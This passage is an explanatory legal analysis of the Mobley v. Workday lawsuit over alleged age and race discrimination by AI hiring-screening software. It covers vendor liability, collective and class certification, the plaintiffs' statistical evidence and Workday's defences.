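She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and removes everyone over 40. The company that made the spreadsheet isn't liable, because its program took no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday to consider a vendor that knowingly sells software which rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers who buy it don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. This responsibility gap comes from splitting one decision between two companies, as in *SCHUFA*, and not from a machine's ability to learn. Lin closed it by making the vendor answerable for the work it had taken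 on.

She didn't extend this to the staff who use the software. An earlier ruling by the appeals court above hers protects individual supervisors from liability, partly because that court expected employers who have to pay damages to control their employees. A hiring manager who followed a bad recommendation from the software would therefore not have to pay damages, even if his bosses blamed him.

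Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as wanting them. California's civil-rights regulations, in force since October 2025, also treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs the employer's traditional functions. The regulations require employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years.

### The age group

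People have to opt in to a collective action, so someone must first tell them that the case exists. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) approved notice to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". This covers only applicants whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

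Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join the lawsuit. Lin replied that a company can't prevent these invitations just because the plaintiffs accuse it of harming many people. More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit.

Her reasoning also removes an obstacle that would have stopped the graduate. Applicants who want the court to end a practice don't have to show that they were qualified or would have got the job. They only have to show that a discriminatory system kept them from competing on equal terms and that they intend to apply again. They may have to show more to get compensation.

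Workday later argued that the age-discrimination law doesn't let applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive reports, but Judge Lin rejected it in March 2026. An applicant's rights may depend on where she sues, unless Congress or the Supreme Court settles the question.

Workday also tried to get the California claims thrown out, arguing that it made no sense to apply California law to a Texan seeking a job in Texas, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. Lin disagreed because Workday has its headquarters in California, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

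### The class motion and Workday's reply

A class action could include far more people, because class members don't usually have to opt in. The plaintiffs argue that a court can decide once whether Workday's screening logic discriminates, because Workday applied the same logic for all its customers. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which Workday disputes, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

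The plaintiffs claim in their motion that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15, according to a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. If these calculations are right, chance can't explain the gaps, but the figures don't show how large the gaps are. Suppose 1.62 million people in each of two groups applied, and the software recommended 50% of one group and 49% of the other. The difference would be about 18 standard deviations, yet the impact ratio would be 0.98, far above the four-fifths mark. The plaintiffs also have to show that the software caused the gaps.

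The applicants suing Workday point out that many rejections arrived at night or at weekends, soon after the person applied. This is good evidence that no one read those applications, but weaker evidence that AI rejected them, because an employer can program an ordinary rule that rejects anyone without a required licence. Judge Lin has said that Workday isn't liable for simply carrying out an employer's own criteria.

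Workday denies that its hiring tools are a single system that a court can judge as a whole. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday's brief describes three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Workday says its customers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately to see whether Workday acted as the employer's agent.

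The pymetrics study found that one vendor's models had adverse impact in some positions and not in others, which supports Workday's claim that a single answer can't apply to everyone. But the researchers could identify those positions because the vendor's records covered all of them, so examining each job doesn't require a separate lawsuit for every applicant.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people in the age group. The applicants can't find this out themselves, because they can't see which features an employer has turned on. In 2025, Workday told Lin that it could see which features were on, and that it could retrieve an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented. Its contracts restrict its access to applicants' personal data but make an exception for court orders. Lin will have to decide whether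 the plaintiffs failed to prove something they could have proved, or whether the missing evidence is a reason to look further.

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had used one of the features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This proves little, because most applicants would report rejection or silence with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, so more than nine in ten applications led to no offer. It would be more useful to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants before and after an employer turned a feature on.

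Comparing applicants by age may be difficult. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't include applicants' ages, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age or give an opinion on causation. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates could help identify older applicants. Those dates might also be used in a statistical test, though some older applicants leave them out.

If Lin refuses to certify the classes and breaks up the age group, applicants will have to sue separately, each with their own lawyers and statisticians. Hoff (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the expense and complexity would make this unrealistic. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, might once have brought such a case for them. But according to Duane Morris, a 2025 executive order by President Trump stops it from relying on disparate impact. State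 agencies can still act under their own laws, and those in California should now have four years of records to examine.
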